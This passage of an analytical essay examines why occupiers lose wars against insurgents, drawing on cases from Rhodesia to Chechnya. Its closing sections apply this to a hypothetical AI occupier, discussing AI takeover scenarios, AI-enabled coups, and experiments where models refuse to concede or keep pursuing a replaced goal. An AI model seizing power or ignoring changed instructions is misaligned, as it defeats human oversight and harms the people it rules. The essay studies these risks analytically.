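It also left Rhodesia almost entirely dependent on South Africa for access to the sea. South Africa wanted calm on its borders more than it wanted Smith in power, and in 1976 it held back fuel and ammunition to make him negotiate. That September he accepted the principle of majority rule within two years, which Britain had failed to get from him in more than a decade of sanctions.

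A shortage of men was an even more basic weakness. By the late 1970s Rhodesia could keep about 25,000 men in the field, but only by taking reservists from their jobs for months every year. In 1979 it was calling up white men as old as 59. By then more than 10,000 guerrillas were operating inside the country, and thousands more were training across the border.

Every call-up took a farmer, mechanic or manager out of the economy that paid for the war. By 1978 more than a thousand whites were emigrating each month, so the white population shrank as the need for soldiers grew. The regime was fighting to preserve white rule but relied on black Rhodesians for most of its regular soldiers and policemen.

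Smith tried to end the war in 1978 through an agreement with moderate black leaders that left whites in control of the army, the police and the courts. An election the following year made Bishop Abel Muzorewa prime minister, but hardly any foreign government recognised him, and the guerrillas fought on. Zambia and Mozambique, which had suffered badly from Rhodesian raids, pressed the guerrilla leaders to compromise as well. In December 1979 the parties signed a settlement in London to end the war, which had killed at least 20,000 people, and Robert Mugabe won the election of February 1980.

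Rhodesia's whites were about as determined as Mack had predicted. They fought for seven years against growing odds, attacked camps in neighbouring countries and forced hundreds of thousands of villagers into guarded settlements. Britain would probably not have done as much to keep Rhodesia. Yet Portugal lasted thirteen years while fighting in three territories, though it had less at stake than its settlers did. Rhodesia could not replace the soldiers it lost, as France could have in Algeria, so an enemy could wear it down militarily. Mack had thought this impossible against a home country beyond the insurgents' reach.

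### South Africa

South Africa's whites were much stronger. They numbered about 5 million in 1990, or roughly 13 per cent of the population. They had armed forces of about 100,000, several hundred thousand reservists, a large arms industry and, for a time, six nuclear weapons. The African National Congress (ANC) began a sabotage campaign in 1961, but its armed wing never held territory or came close to defeating the army. Mack correctly judged that insurgents would find this regime extremely hard to beat.

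The regime was economically vulnerable because Black workers mined the gold and coal, ran most of the factory machinery and did the domestic work in white households. The government could arrest their leaders and move their families to remote "homelands", but it could not do without their labour. In 1979 it began to legalise Black trade unions, partly because it hoped to control them, and by the mid-1980s the unions were among its most effective opponents.

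The miners' strike of August 1987 shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. About 300,000 men stopped work for three weeks in the largest miners' strike in the country's history. The companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and did not meet the union's wage demand. But the owners still needed black workers, and many business leaders had already concluded that they would have to deal with the ANC.

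The townships had been in revolt since 1984. Troops and mass detentions had suppressed most of the unrest by 1987, but they alarmed foreign investors. In 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, refused to renew its loans and others followed, which forced the government to suspend repayment of much of its foreign debt. The United States Congress imposed sanctions a year later. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate from those of a falling gold price and the cost of the war in Namibia and Angola, but together they left the economy barely growing.

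The Soviet bloc's collapse then weakened the ANC's main backer and made whites think a communist takeover was much less likely. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC and freed Nelson Mandela. White voters were also a domestic audience, and 69 per cent of them voted to continue the negotiations in the referendum of March 1992. The first election open to all adults followed in April 1994.

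Most of these voters had no other country that would take them in, so by Mack's reasoning they should have fought on. They could accept the settlement because it threatened their power but not their survival. It protected property and civil servants' pensions and gave de Klerk's party seats in the first cabinet. Mack had described such conflicts as zero-sum, but both sides wanted a working economy, and neither could have one while the conflict lasted.

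In both countries, the settlers depended on things that outside powers could cut off and on the labour of the black people they ruled. Their need for that labour also limited what they could achieve by force, because a government that killed or expelled its workforce would have ruined itself. Settlers in Australia and most of North America came to outnumber the indigenous peoples and needed little of their labour, and no indigenous movement there has ended settler rule.

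## Whether unrestrained force wins

South Africa's government could not kill or expel the workers its economy depended on. An occupier that needed nothing from the population, and had no voters or allies to object, could use any amount of violence. Many people assume it would then win, and Merom's account of democratic restraint relies on that assumption.

To test whether unrestrained force wins, it is better to look at what armies did to civilians and how the insurgents fared afterwards than to compare democracies with autocracies. Democracies are not reliably gentler. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that in wars between states from 1900 to 2003, democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians.

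### Matching the enemy's strategy

Arreguín-Toft gives the strong side two strategies, direct attack and barbarism. In a direct attack, it tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or capture what they are defending. In barbarism, it systematically violates the laws of war, above all by murdering, torturing and raping noncombatants. The weak side can choose direct defence, in which its army tries to stop the attacker, or guerrilla warfare.

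| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong | The larger army wins the battles |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak | Guerrillas avoid battle and the war drags on |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak | Attacks on civilians stiffen resistance, as in London in 1940 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong | Guerrillas lose the people who feed and hide them |

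Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, so they are betting that the enemy will show some restraint. When the British took the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were almost evenly split over whether to surrender. They decided to fight a guerrilla war because they trusted the British to behave with civility.

Arreguín-Toft pools the four pairings into two groups, according to which side was expected to win. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars it was expected to win, and the weak side won 63 per cent of the others. The wars that the strong side was expected to win lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others lasted 4.9.

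The 76 per cent figure also covers all the wars between conventional armies, so these figures do not show that barbarism defeats guerrillas. If conventional wars make up most of that group, the rate could be that high even if barbarism usually failed. Arreguín-Toft's breakdown by period implies that the other group contains only about 22 of 170 wars, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around its 63 per cent runs from roughly 43 to 83 per cent.

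The theory also explains little of the weak side's growing success. The share of asymmetric wars with pairings that favour the weak side rose from 6 per cent in the early nineteenth century to 22 per cent after 1950. If the weak side wins 63 per cent of wars with such pairings and 24 per cent of the rest, that change would raise its overall share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but the actual rise was about 40 points.

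Arreguín-Toft's example of successful barbarism is Russia's conquest of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns in dense beech forest and vanished. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. The theory predicts a quick victory, but the Russians took 29 years to win. In this account, removing the guerrillas' hiding places seems to have mattered more than terrorising the population.

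### What force can take and what it cannot

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) gives another reason superior force can fail. An army can achieve some aims by itself, such as seizing an island or overthrowing a government, but others depend on the opponent complying, for example by changing a policy or obeying a new ruler. In 2003 American forces removed Saddam Hussein's government in three weeks, then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept its replacement.

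A war's aim also affects how well a government can predict the lives and money it will take. Planners can predict this fairly well when the aim is to seize something, because it depends mainly on the two armies, which they can measure. When the aim is to make an opponent comply, it depends on how much the opponent will endure before giving in, and planners often learn that only by fighting. Strong states are therefore more likely to start a war they later abandon when the aim is compliance.

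Sullivan tested this on 122 wars and military interventions by major powers since the Second World War. The major powers failed to achieve their main political aim in almost 40 per cent of operations against weaker opponents. They failed more often when the aim depended on the opponent's compliance, and military superiority helped less in those cases. The result depends on identifying one main aim for each war, which is often a matter of judgement. The invasion of Iraq was a quick success if the aim was to remove Saddam, but not if it was to create a stable ally.

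Occupiers can take a country by force, but most need some cooperation from its people to tax it, run its factories or find hidden weapons. An occupier that wanted only the land could drive the people out. Russia ended organised resistance in the western Caucasus in the 1860s by expelling hundreds of thousands of Circassians to the Ottoman Empire, which left hardly anyone to resist.

### The case for harshness

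Byman (2016), in *Death Solves All Problems*, argues that Western writers underestimate how often authoritarian governments defeat insurgents. These governments watch people closely, control travel and punish anyone they suspect, which makes it hard for a movement to organise. They also censor news of the war and plant agents among the rebels. He quotes Zhukov's conclusion from Russia's long record that "repression works, but not in moderation". Mild repression makes enemies without stopping them from organising, whereas extreme repression can leave them without food, recruits or a place to meet.

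Byman cites a RAND count in which autocracies won 16 of 40 wars against insurgents and lost 12, with mixed results in most of the rest. The table in RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, gives autocracies 19 wins and 14 losses in 44 wars. By either count, autocracies won 57 or 58 per cent of the wars with a clear winner.

That is a respectable record, but it is weak evidence for harshness. The count does not separate the most brutal autocracies from the rest, and Anastasio Somoza's government in Nicaragua fell to the Sandinista rebels in 1979 despite repressing people on a vast scale. In the same table, democracies won nine wars and lost none, but that record is misleading too, because RAND classifies each war by the local government's system. It therefore counts the American defeat in Vietnam as the South Vietnamese government's, and it lists colonial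 governments separately, with two wins and six losses.

*Victory without peace*, a study of what happens after one state conquers another, makes the narrower argument that a conqueror cannot expect to win over the people it has just defeated, so it has to deter them by responding to the first signs of opposition quickly and often brutally. This is plausible because early resisters are few and others are waiting to see what happens to them. But speed and troop numbers may explain much of the deterrence that the study attributes to brutality. RAND cites an estimate that the American zone of Germany after 1945 had more than 100 American soldiers per thousand inhabitants. The coalition in Iraq had fewer than seven per thousand. Germans had much less opportunity than Iraqis to start an insurgency, whether or not they feared massacre.

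### Camps and deportations

The British in South Africa turned to harsh methods when ordinary ones failed. From 1900 they burned thousands of Boer farms and moved the families into concentration camps to deny the guerrillas food, shelter and information. Arreguín-Toft estimates that up to 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, and notes that the British had not intended these deaths. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps.

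The Boers surrendered in May 1902, but the camps were only part of the reason. The British had also divided the country with lines of barbed wire and about 8,000 small forts, and mounted columns hunted the guerrillas between these lines. The camps even freed the guerrillas from looking after their families. In December 1901 the British commander, Lord Kitchener, told his columns to stop bringing families in, which left the guerrillas with women and children to feed in a ruined countryside.

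Britain also offered generous terms. It paid £3 million towards reconstruction, promised the Boers self-government, and agreed not to consider votes for Black Africans until they had it. In 1907 the Transvaal, one of the two defeated republics, elected a government led by the former Boer general Louis Botha. Britain kept the territory in its empire but needed the Boers' agreement to govern it.

The Soviet Union offered far less to the peoples on its western border. In the Baltic states and western Ukraine, nationalist guerrillas fought the return of Soviet rule from 1944, some into the early 1950s. Byman estimates that the Soviet government deported about 10 per cent of the Baltic population during and after the Second World War. One operation in March 1949 removed more than 90,000 people in a few days. In western Ukraine, according to a 1953 Soviet leadership document, over 153,000 people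 had been killed, 134,000 arrested and 203,000 deported since 1944.

Deportation worked partly by fear, since anyone who fed a guerrilla risked exile to Siberia with their whole family. It also removed the farmers the guerrillas depended on, and the collective farms that replaced private ones left little food to spare. But the security police also used subtler methods, offering amnesties, recruiting local militias and sending agents disguised as guerrillas into the villages, so that nobody knew whom to trust.

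The Soviet campaigns in the Baltic states and Ukraine are the strongest evidence that extreme repression can destroy a determined insurgency. They succeeded against people who were fighting for independence and regarded the Soviets as foreign occupiers. The bitterness lasted, and all four countries left the Soviet Union when it weakened in 1990 and 1991. Even so, an occupier that holds a territory for forty years after the fighting has achieved most of what it wanted.

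Few counterinsurgency campaigns of any kind secure lasting control, and governments often stop the attacks without achieving it. Of the 191 insurgencies that Zhukov analysed, governments contained 107, but only 32 ended with at least five years of peace and unchallenged government authority.

### Violence that gives no reason to comply

The main argument against harshness comes from Stathis Kalyvas, who distinguishes selective from indiscriminate violence. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains that selective violence targets individuals for what the army thinks they have done, while indiscriminate violence targets a group, such as everyone who lives in a village.

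Violence gives a villager a reason to stay out of an insurgency only if helping the insurgents is more dangerous than not helping them:

deterrence = P(harm | helps the insurgents) − P(harm | stays out)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army with good informers kills 20 per cent of those who help the insurgents and 1 per cent of those who do not. Villagers then have a strong reason not to help. If the army bombs the village instead, it might kill 10 per cent of each group, so refusing to help makes no one safer. If the insurgents have tunnels and lookouts, the bombing might kill 7 per cent of those who help and 10 per cent of those who do not, so helping is safer.

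More force does not solve this problem. If the army doubles the bombing, the risk rises to 14 per cent for people who join the insurgents and 20 per cent for those who don't, so the safety advantage of joining grows from 3 points to 6. Revenge can increase recruitment further, but even people who care only about staying alive have a reason to join.

Kocher and colleagues tested the argument with records from South Vietnam. In 1969 American advisers regularly rated how much control the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, had over each hamlet. The researchers combined ratings for more than 10,000 hamlets with pilots' reports of where they dropped bombs, and counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike fell within two kilometres of its centre.

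Among hamlets fully under insurgent control in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September remained so in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets mostly under insurgent control, 39 per cent of those bombed moved towards government control, compared with 50 per cent of those not bombed.

Bombing was heaviest where the Viet Cong were strongest, so part of this difference probably existed before the bombing. To account for this, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that weren't bombed. In the matched data, bombing still made a hamlet under full insurgent control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

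They also used each hamlet's earlier ratings to isolate the effect of bombing, which produced much larger estimates. One estimate implies that bombing moved a hamlet nine points towards the insurgents, which is impossible on a one-to-five scale. This is probably because the earlier ratings reflected insurgent strength that the later ones missed. The matched comparison is more believable, although it could still mislead if commanders bombed places where they had other reasons to expect trouble. It is good evidence that bombing did not help the government, and reasonable evidence that it did harm.

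Violence against civilians can also create the insurgency it is meant to prevent. Using worldwide data, Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020) found that ethnic groups were more likely to become involved in civil war if the state had targeted their civilians. Governments may attack groups they already expect to rebel, which could explain part of this link.

### Partisans under German occupation

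Nazi Germany was among the least restrained occupiers. In September 1941 the German high command ordered its forces to execute 50 to 100 people for every German soldier killed by resistance fighters. The next month, German troops shot about 2,800 men and boys around the Serbian town of Kragujevac. In Belarus they burned hundreds of villages, often with the inhabitants inside.

The partisans survived in both Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Reprisals helped break the uprising in Serbia by the end of 1941, but Josip Broz Tito's communists retreated to Bosnia and had perhaps 300,000 fighters by late 1943. Italy's surrender had given them large stocks of weapons, and the Allies were sending supplies. In the occupied Soviet territories, German demands for forced labour gave young people another reason to flee to the forests, where the Red Army supplied partisans by air.

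The effects of repression are easy to misread. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) recounts how German tanks levelled the village of Liakhovo, in north-western Russia, in 1941 after partisans destroyed a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill found that existing bands had split in half because German violence had made it too dangerous to operate in large groups, so the rise did not reflect a surge in resistance. Repression held down partisan attacks there until the autumn of 1943, when people could see that Germany was losing.

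German terror had some effect while Germany seemed likely to stay. It became much less effective once the Red Army was coming back and would punish collaborators, because obedience no longer looked like the safer choice.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's main evidence comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. He compared 73 settlements that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with 74 that were within range but were not shelled. The choice of targets was close to random. Most of the fire came from a base at Shali, where doctrine called for barrages at irregular times without evidence of enemy movement. Much of the rest came from the base at Khankala, fired by drunken soldiers or by accident. The recorded strikes killed at least 265 people.

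Lyall matched the settlement hit in each of 159 strikes with a similar one that had not been shelled, using features such as population, poverty, altitude and recent insurgent attacks. He then compared attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled settlements | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar settlements not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

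The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24 per cent of the earlier level in the shelled settlements. Across all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 136). Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents do not seem to have moved there.

Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop. This differs from the deterrence in Kalyvas's argument. One villager cannot avoid a shell by staying out of the insurgency, but a whole village may be able to push the insurgents away. Kocher and colleagues think this was easier in Chechnya than in Vietnam, because the Chechen insurgents were mostly local men organised village by village. The Viet Cong could ignore local complaints because they had a party hierarchy and help from North Vietnam.

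The two studies also differ in what they measure, since the Chechnya study counts insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues prefer to measure control, because an area may have few attacks either when the government controls it or when the insurgents control it so firmly that they have nobody to attack. In Chechnya, where the insurgency was shrinking, fewer attacks more likely meant weaker insurgents, but the data cannot prove it.

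Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the whole war from 90-day periods. *Random or Retributive?*, co-written by David Siroky and based on interviews and observation in Chechen villages, also argues that a local, short-term fall in attacks does not prove that the violence worked. A man who wants to avenge a relative can wait a year and strike in another district. Lyall's study is still the best evidence that indiscriminate violence does not always backfire, at least in the short term.

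### What separates the cases

Brutality alone does not predict the outcome, because both winners and losers used it. The campaigns differed much more in whether the insurgents could get outside help, whether the occupier controlled people's movements, and how much it knew about them.

| Campaign | Outside help for insurgents | Control of movement | Local information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
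| Britain in South Africa | Very little | Strong | Good | Boers surrendered on terms |
| Soviet Union in the Baltic states and western Ukraine | Very little | Strong | Good | Insurgents destroyed |
| Russia in Chechnya after 1999 | Limited | Fairly strong | Improved over time | Insurgents largely suppressed |
| Germany in Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union | Large by 1943 | Weak outside towns | Uneven | Partisans survived |
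| United States in Vietnam | Large | Weak | Poor | Occupier withdrew |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | Large | Weak | Poor | Occupier withdrew |

Insurgents' isolation is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. RAND found that when insurgents had no safe haven, governments won about four times as often as they lost. It also found that unrestrained violence had a fair chance of quickly crushing insurgents who operated only in cities, but that those with rural support could retreat and recover.

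The Soviet campaigns in Lithuania and Afghanistan are the clearest example, because the same state fought both without a free press or elections. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces bombed villages and destroyed irrigation systems. Perhaps a million Afghans died, and about five million others fled abroad, mainly to Pakistan and Iran. The Soviets had deported the Lithuanian guerrillas' supporters to Siberia, where they could not help, but Afghan refugees gathered in camps across the Pakistani border, where the insurgents found recruits and the United States sent weapons.

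Controlling people's movement can work without mass killing. In Malaya in the early 1950s, the British moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food to keep it from the guerrillas. This was coercive but far less deadly than the South African camps, and Britain combined it with a promise of independence. France also resettled huge numbers of Algerian villagers, and its army was winning when France withdrew for political reasons.

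Better information allows an occupier to use less violence. The French officer and theorist David Galula, whom Byman quotes, doubted that an insurgency could spread where there was no privacy and parents were afraid to talk in front of their children. If an occupier can identify the people who help insurgents, it can punish only them, which gives everyone else a reason to obey. Lyall's *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010) found that insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens than after similar sweeps by Russians. The Chechens knew the families and could tell who was missing.

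Six well-known campaigns cannot show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a state that seals a border and registers every household also learns more about the people inside. The occupier's aims also matter, because they determine whether obedience brings any safety. Britain promised the Boers their farms and self-government if they stopped fighting. German plans for eastern Europe involved starving or expelling much of the population, so even people who obeyed had reason to fear a German victory.

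## Which explanations of defeat would apply to an AI occupier

Every occupier so far has depended on people, including soldiers who could desert and colleagues who could plot, but an AI occupier might depend on neither. No AI occupier has existed, so the evidence consists of arguments about how one could arise, experiments on current AI models, and the history of human occupiers that resemble one in some way.

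### How AI systems could come to rule

*AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory article on AI risk, links an AI system's behaviour to its power relative to people. A weak system might obey people and one of roughly equal power might trade with them, but a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The article offers the analogy that humans, though physically weaker, would win a war against an equal number of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. The analogy is of limited use for understanding occupation, however, because people rarely need chimpanzees to obey them.

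Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumes that training the first system with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A developer could then use the same amount of computing to run the system for

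10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each, or about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more hardware, recruit human allies and build weapons in places that were hard to shut down.

Some readers of the argument objected that a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could not afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that the developer would probably get the money once the system had proved so valuable. Readers also objected that AI systems with even slightly different goals might fail to cooperate. Karnofsky accepted that this was uncertain, but thought that systems built in similar ways might well have similar goals. Another reader expected people to unite against a takeover more readily than they do in civil wars, because a takeover would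 be bad for nearly everyone. Mack saw people in occupied countries unite in the same way.

Karnofsky's argument is about whether AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Killing everyone would leave nobody to occupy, but enslaving or containing them would be an occupation. The French army's record in Algeria shows that an occupier can be strong enough to win the fighting and still leave.

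### People who rule through AI

A small group of people might also rule through AI forces. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, argues that such a group could use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate or at least stand aside. If AI systems could do those people's work, the leaders would no longer have to persuade them.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this could happen without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi, she describes an elite with such powerful AI that elections, law, public pressure and the threat of strikes stop having much effect. These checks could all formally remain, but the elite could carry out even the largest projects without other people's labour.

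*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. In the case of an occupation, they have to explain why no rival, foreign state or member of the ruling group could force the occupier out.

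A group that rules through AI still has a domestic audience, though a tiny one. Its members can conspire against their leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did, and so can the engineers who maintain the systems. But the group no longer needs army officers like the captains who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI systems would leave room for people to disobey.

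Replacing the captains with AI creates a new danger for the ruler. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it could take power for itself. A human dictatorship with AI forces could therefore become an occupation by AI without further fighting. If the AI handed power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that it was obedient.

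### Whether anyone could remove an AI ruler

If a single AI system ruled for its own ends and nobody could switch it off or retrain it, it would have no domestic audience. Many systems ruling together would have one only if they formed factions like those that Mack thinks force human occupiers to withdraw.

Copies of one model might not divide in this way. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with 175 people in a game where players choose which potions to learn to brew. People's choices varied widely, but most of the models played much the same way each time. The game is very simple, but the result suggests that copies of a model may disagree less about goals than members of a human elite do.

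*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios and repeated every prompt five times with the answers in random order. All five responses agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation.

Inconsistency of this kind would not create factions. A faction needs members who keep wanting the same thing, whereas random differences between copies would average out over thousands of decisions. The differences between models were more systematic. The share of responses in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models. An alliance of AI systems from different developers could therefore have lasting disagreements that insurgents might be able to exploit.

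### Lost machines

Insurgents who destroy an AI occupier's machines still impose the cost of replacing them. But losing a machine doesn't have the political effect of a soldier's death, because a machine has no family and no hometown newspaper to report its loss.

Human governments have similar reasons to prefer machines. Vision of Humanity describes an argument that China, Russia and Germany are coming to need machines that can fight because they are short of people. The argument rests partly on Russia's losses in Ukraine and Germany's struggle to find enough volunteers for its army.

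The supply of such machines is still small. The world's two leading manufacturers of humanoid robots, both Chinese, each sold more than 5,000 in 2025. Matching even the coalition's inadequate ratio in Iraq, nearly seven soldiers per thousand inhabitants, would take almost 70,000 machines in a territory of 10 million people, although cameras and drones could do some of the work.

Casualties are also evidence of how a war is going, and an AI occupier would get the same evidence from destroyed machines. Even if it did not mind the losses, they could lower its estimate of p, the yearly chance that the insurgents collapse.

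### Whether AI systems tire of a losing war

An AI system does not get homesick or resent repeated tours of duty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that military leaders will conclude that such systems are "free from human limitations". But we cannot infer from the absence of these limitations how long an AI system would persist with a failing goal. Researchers have begun to test this, with very mixed results.

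The most striking evidence of persistence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

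Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The scenarios gave them some reason to treat concessions this way, since in several a leader who backed down would lose allies or endanger the regime. No game lasted more than 40 turns, so the results show that the models refused to concede in a crisis but provide little evidence about whether they would endure for decades.

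Molinaro and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to the decision to stay or leave. Players filled a net with one kind of sea animal while the offers for each kind kept changing. Players who switched to a better offer lost their progress. The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. The ideal value is zero, and a higher value means the player persists too long.

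| Player | Average advantage needed to switch |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 |
| People | 3.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Persistence also hurt performance, as GPT-5 filled fewer nets than people did. An occupier with the same habit would keep holding territory after it had better uses for its resources.

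A single model can also behave in opposite ways. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini played an executive who funds one of two divisions and later divides another $20 million between them. In the original experiment, people tended to give more money to the division they had chosen if it was failing. The model gave its chosen division an average of $4.65 million if it had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well.

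This restraint disappeared under other conditions. Two instances of the model that deliberated as equals kept backing the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge and the other advised. The model also gave a failing division 69 per cent of the money when the prompt tied the executive's career and savings to that division. If the first result carried over to war, a council of equal AI systems might be much slower to withdraw than one system deciding alone.

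Developers partly determine how persistent a system is. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), AI agents gave up too early when their training horizon was short and carried on too long when it was quadrupled. Some agents trained with the longer horizon wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

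A system can also keep going because it fails to register a change of instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed investments. Newer models held to their assigned goal for 30 rounds under pressure to abandon it, though several drifted after taking over from a weaker model that had already drifted. When the researchers replaced the goal partway through, two models consistently kept pursuing the old one. An AI force with that fault might continue an occupation after its owners had ordered it to leave.

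An AI occupier would also need competence to endure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that AI agents' performance falls sharply when success depends on a long chain of connected actions, and governing a hostile country would require a very long one. AI systems are improving quickly, so this limit may not last.

We can reasonably assume that an AI occupier would not tire, but it might still quit. If it judged its prospects accurately, it would abandon a hopeless war even without being tired, as o4-mini abandoned a failing investment when it decided alone.

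### The explanations compared

| Explanation of defeat | What decides the war | Would it apply to an AI occupier? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest asymmetry | Which side has more at stake | Only if it could leave without losing much | It might leave early or never |
| Division at home | Whether factions can force a change of policy | Not if one system decides, but possibly if several do | Insurgents may have nobody to influence |
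| Democratic restraint | What voters will tolerate | No | Deaths and protests do not force withdrawal |
| Nationalism | How strongly people resent foreign rule | Yes | Resistance is likely |
| Poor local knowledge | Whether the army can identify insurgents | Uncertain | Surveillance might replace local contacts |
| Strategy | How each side fights | Yes | Guerrillas may survive by avoiding battle |
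| Outside support | Whether insurgents have suppliers and a refuge | Yes, unless it rules everywhere | Independent states could keep a revolt alive |

Nationalism, local knowledge, strategy and outside support all affect p. None of them depends on the occupier having voters, so an AI occupier could face a long insurgency even if nothing at home pushed it to leave.

Local knowledge is the hardest of these explanations to judge. An army of machines would be an extreme case of the mechanised force that Lyall and Wilson describe. But an AI occupier could read messages in every local language and track everyone's movements. If that let it tell insurgents from civilians, it could punish selectively.

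Mack argues that occupiers cannot fully mobilise for a limited war, but sets aside a holy war with popular backing as a possible exception. An AI occupier without factions could be another, because it could commit everything it had to a territory of minor importance, though it would still have to give up other uses of those resources.

### How low the threshold falls

In the model of staying or leaving, an occupier stays another year if p is at least (c − b)/V, where V is the value of victory, c the yearly cost and b the yearly benefit. The table starts from the earlier example, in which political costs made up 16 of the yearly cost of 20, and changes the example's invented numbers one at a time.

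| Occupier | V | c | b | Lowest p at which it stays | Average wait for collapse at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human government | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 5 years |
| No political cost | 100 | 4 | 0 | 4% | 25 years |
| Also values victory ten times as much | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.4% | 250 years |
| Also gains 5 a year from the territory | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | Stays at any p | No limit |

In the last case, the occupier never leaves, even if the insurgents never collapse, because it gains more from holding the territory each year than it loses. An AI system that depended on the territory's power stations or chip factories might be in this position. A few human occupiers have been too, and the political damage they suffered was not enough to make them leave.

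Suppose an insurgency has a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If the human government knows this, it leaves at once. The occupier without political costs is barely willing to stay, but if it does, the insurgency has a 34 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years and an 87 per cent chance within fifty. In this example, the machines have an advantage because they stay longer, not because they fight better.

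A small human group that rules through AI would fall between these cases. If it lost 2 a year to quarrels among its members and 4 in other ways, its threshold would be 6 per cent.

Removing the political cost does not guarantee a long occupation, however. If an AI occupier valued victory at only 20, a yearly cost of 4 would put its threshold at 20 per cent, the same as the human government's. At a value of 10, it would need a 40 per cent chance and would leave sooner than the humans. How long it would stay therefore depends on what it wants the territory for, which we cannot infer from its lack of voters.

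The insurgents' decision changes too. If they become convinced that the occupier will never leave, they have much less reason to fight. This raises p and makes the occupation easier, as seems to have happened for a time in German-occupied Russia. But insurgents have no reason to stop if they expect the occupier to kill them anyway, are fighting for revenge, or hope to win something short of its departure.

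### Why Lyall's null result does not settle the question

Lyall's comparison of democracies with autocracies cannot show what would happen without any audience, because every ruler in it depended on somebody. A simple formula for the chance of defeat shows how little the comparison rules out:

P(defeat) = a + d × D + g × A

Lyall's result concerns the effect of being a democracy rather than an autocracy. It doesn't measure the effect of having people who can punish or desert the ruler, because every ruler in the data had such people. That effect can't be separated from the baseline, which is the likelihood of defeat for an autocrat whom nobody could punish or desert. Only the sum of the two can be estimated.

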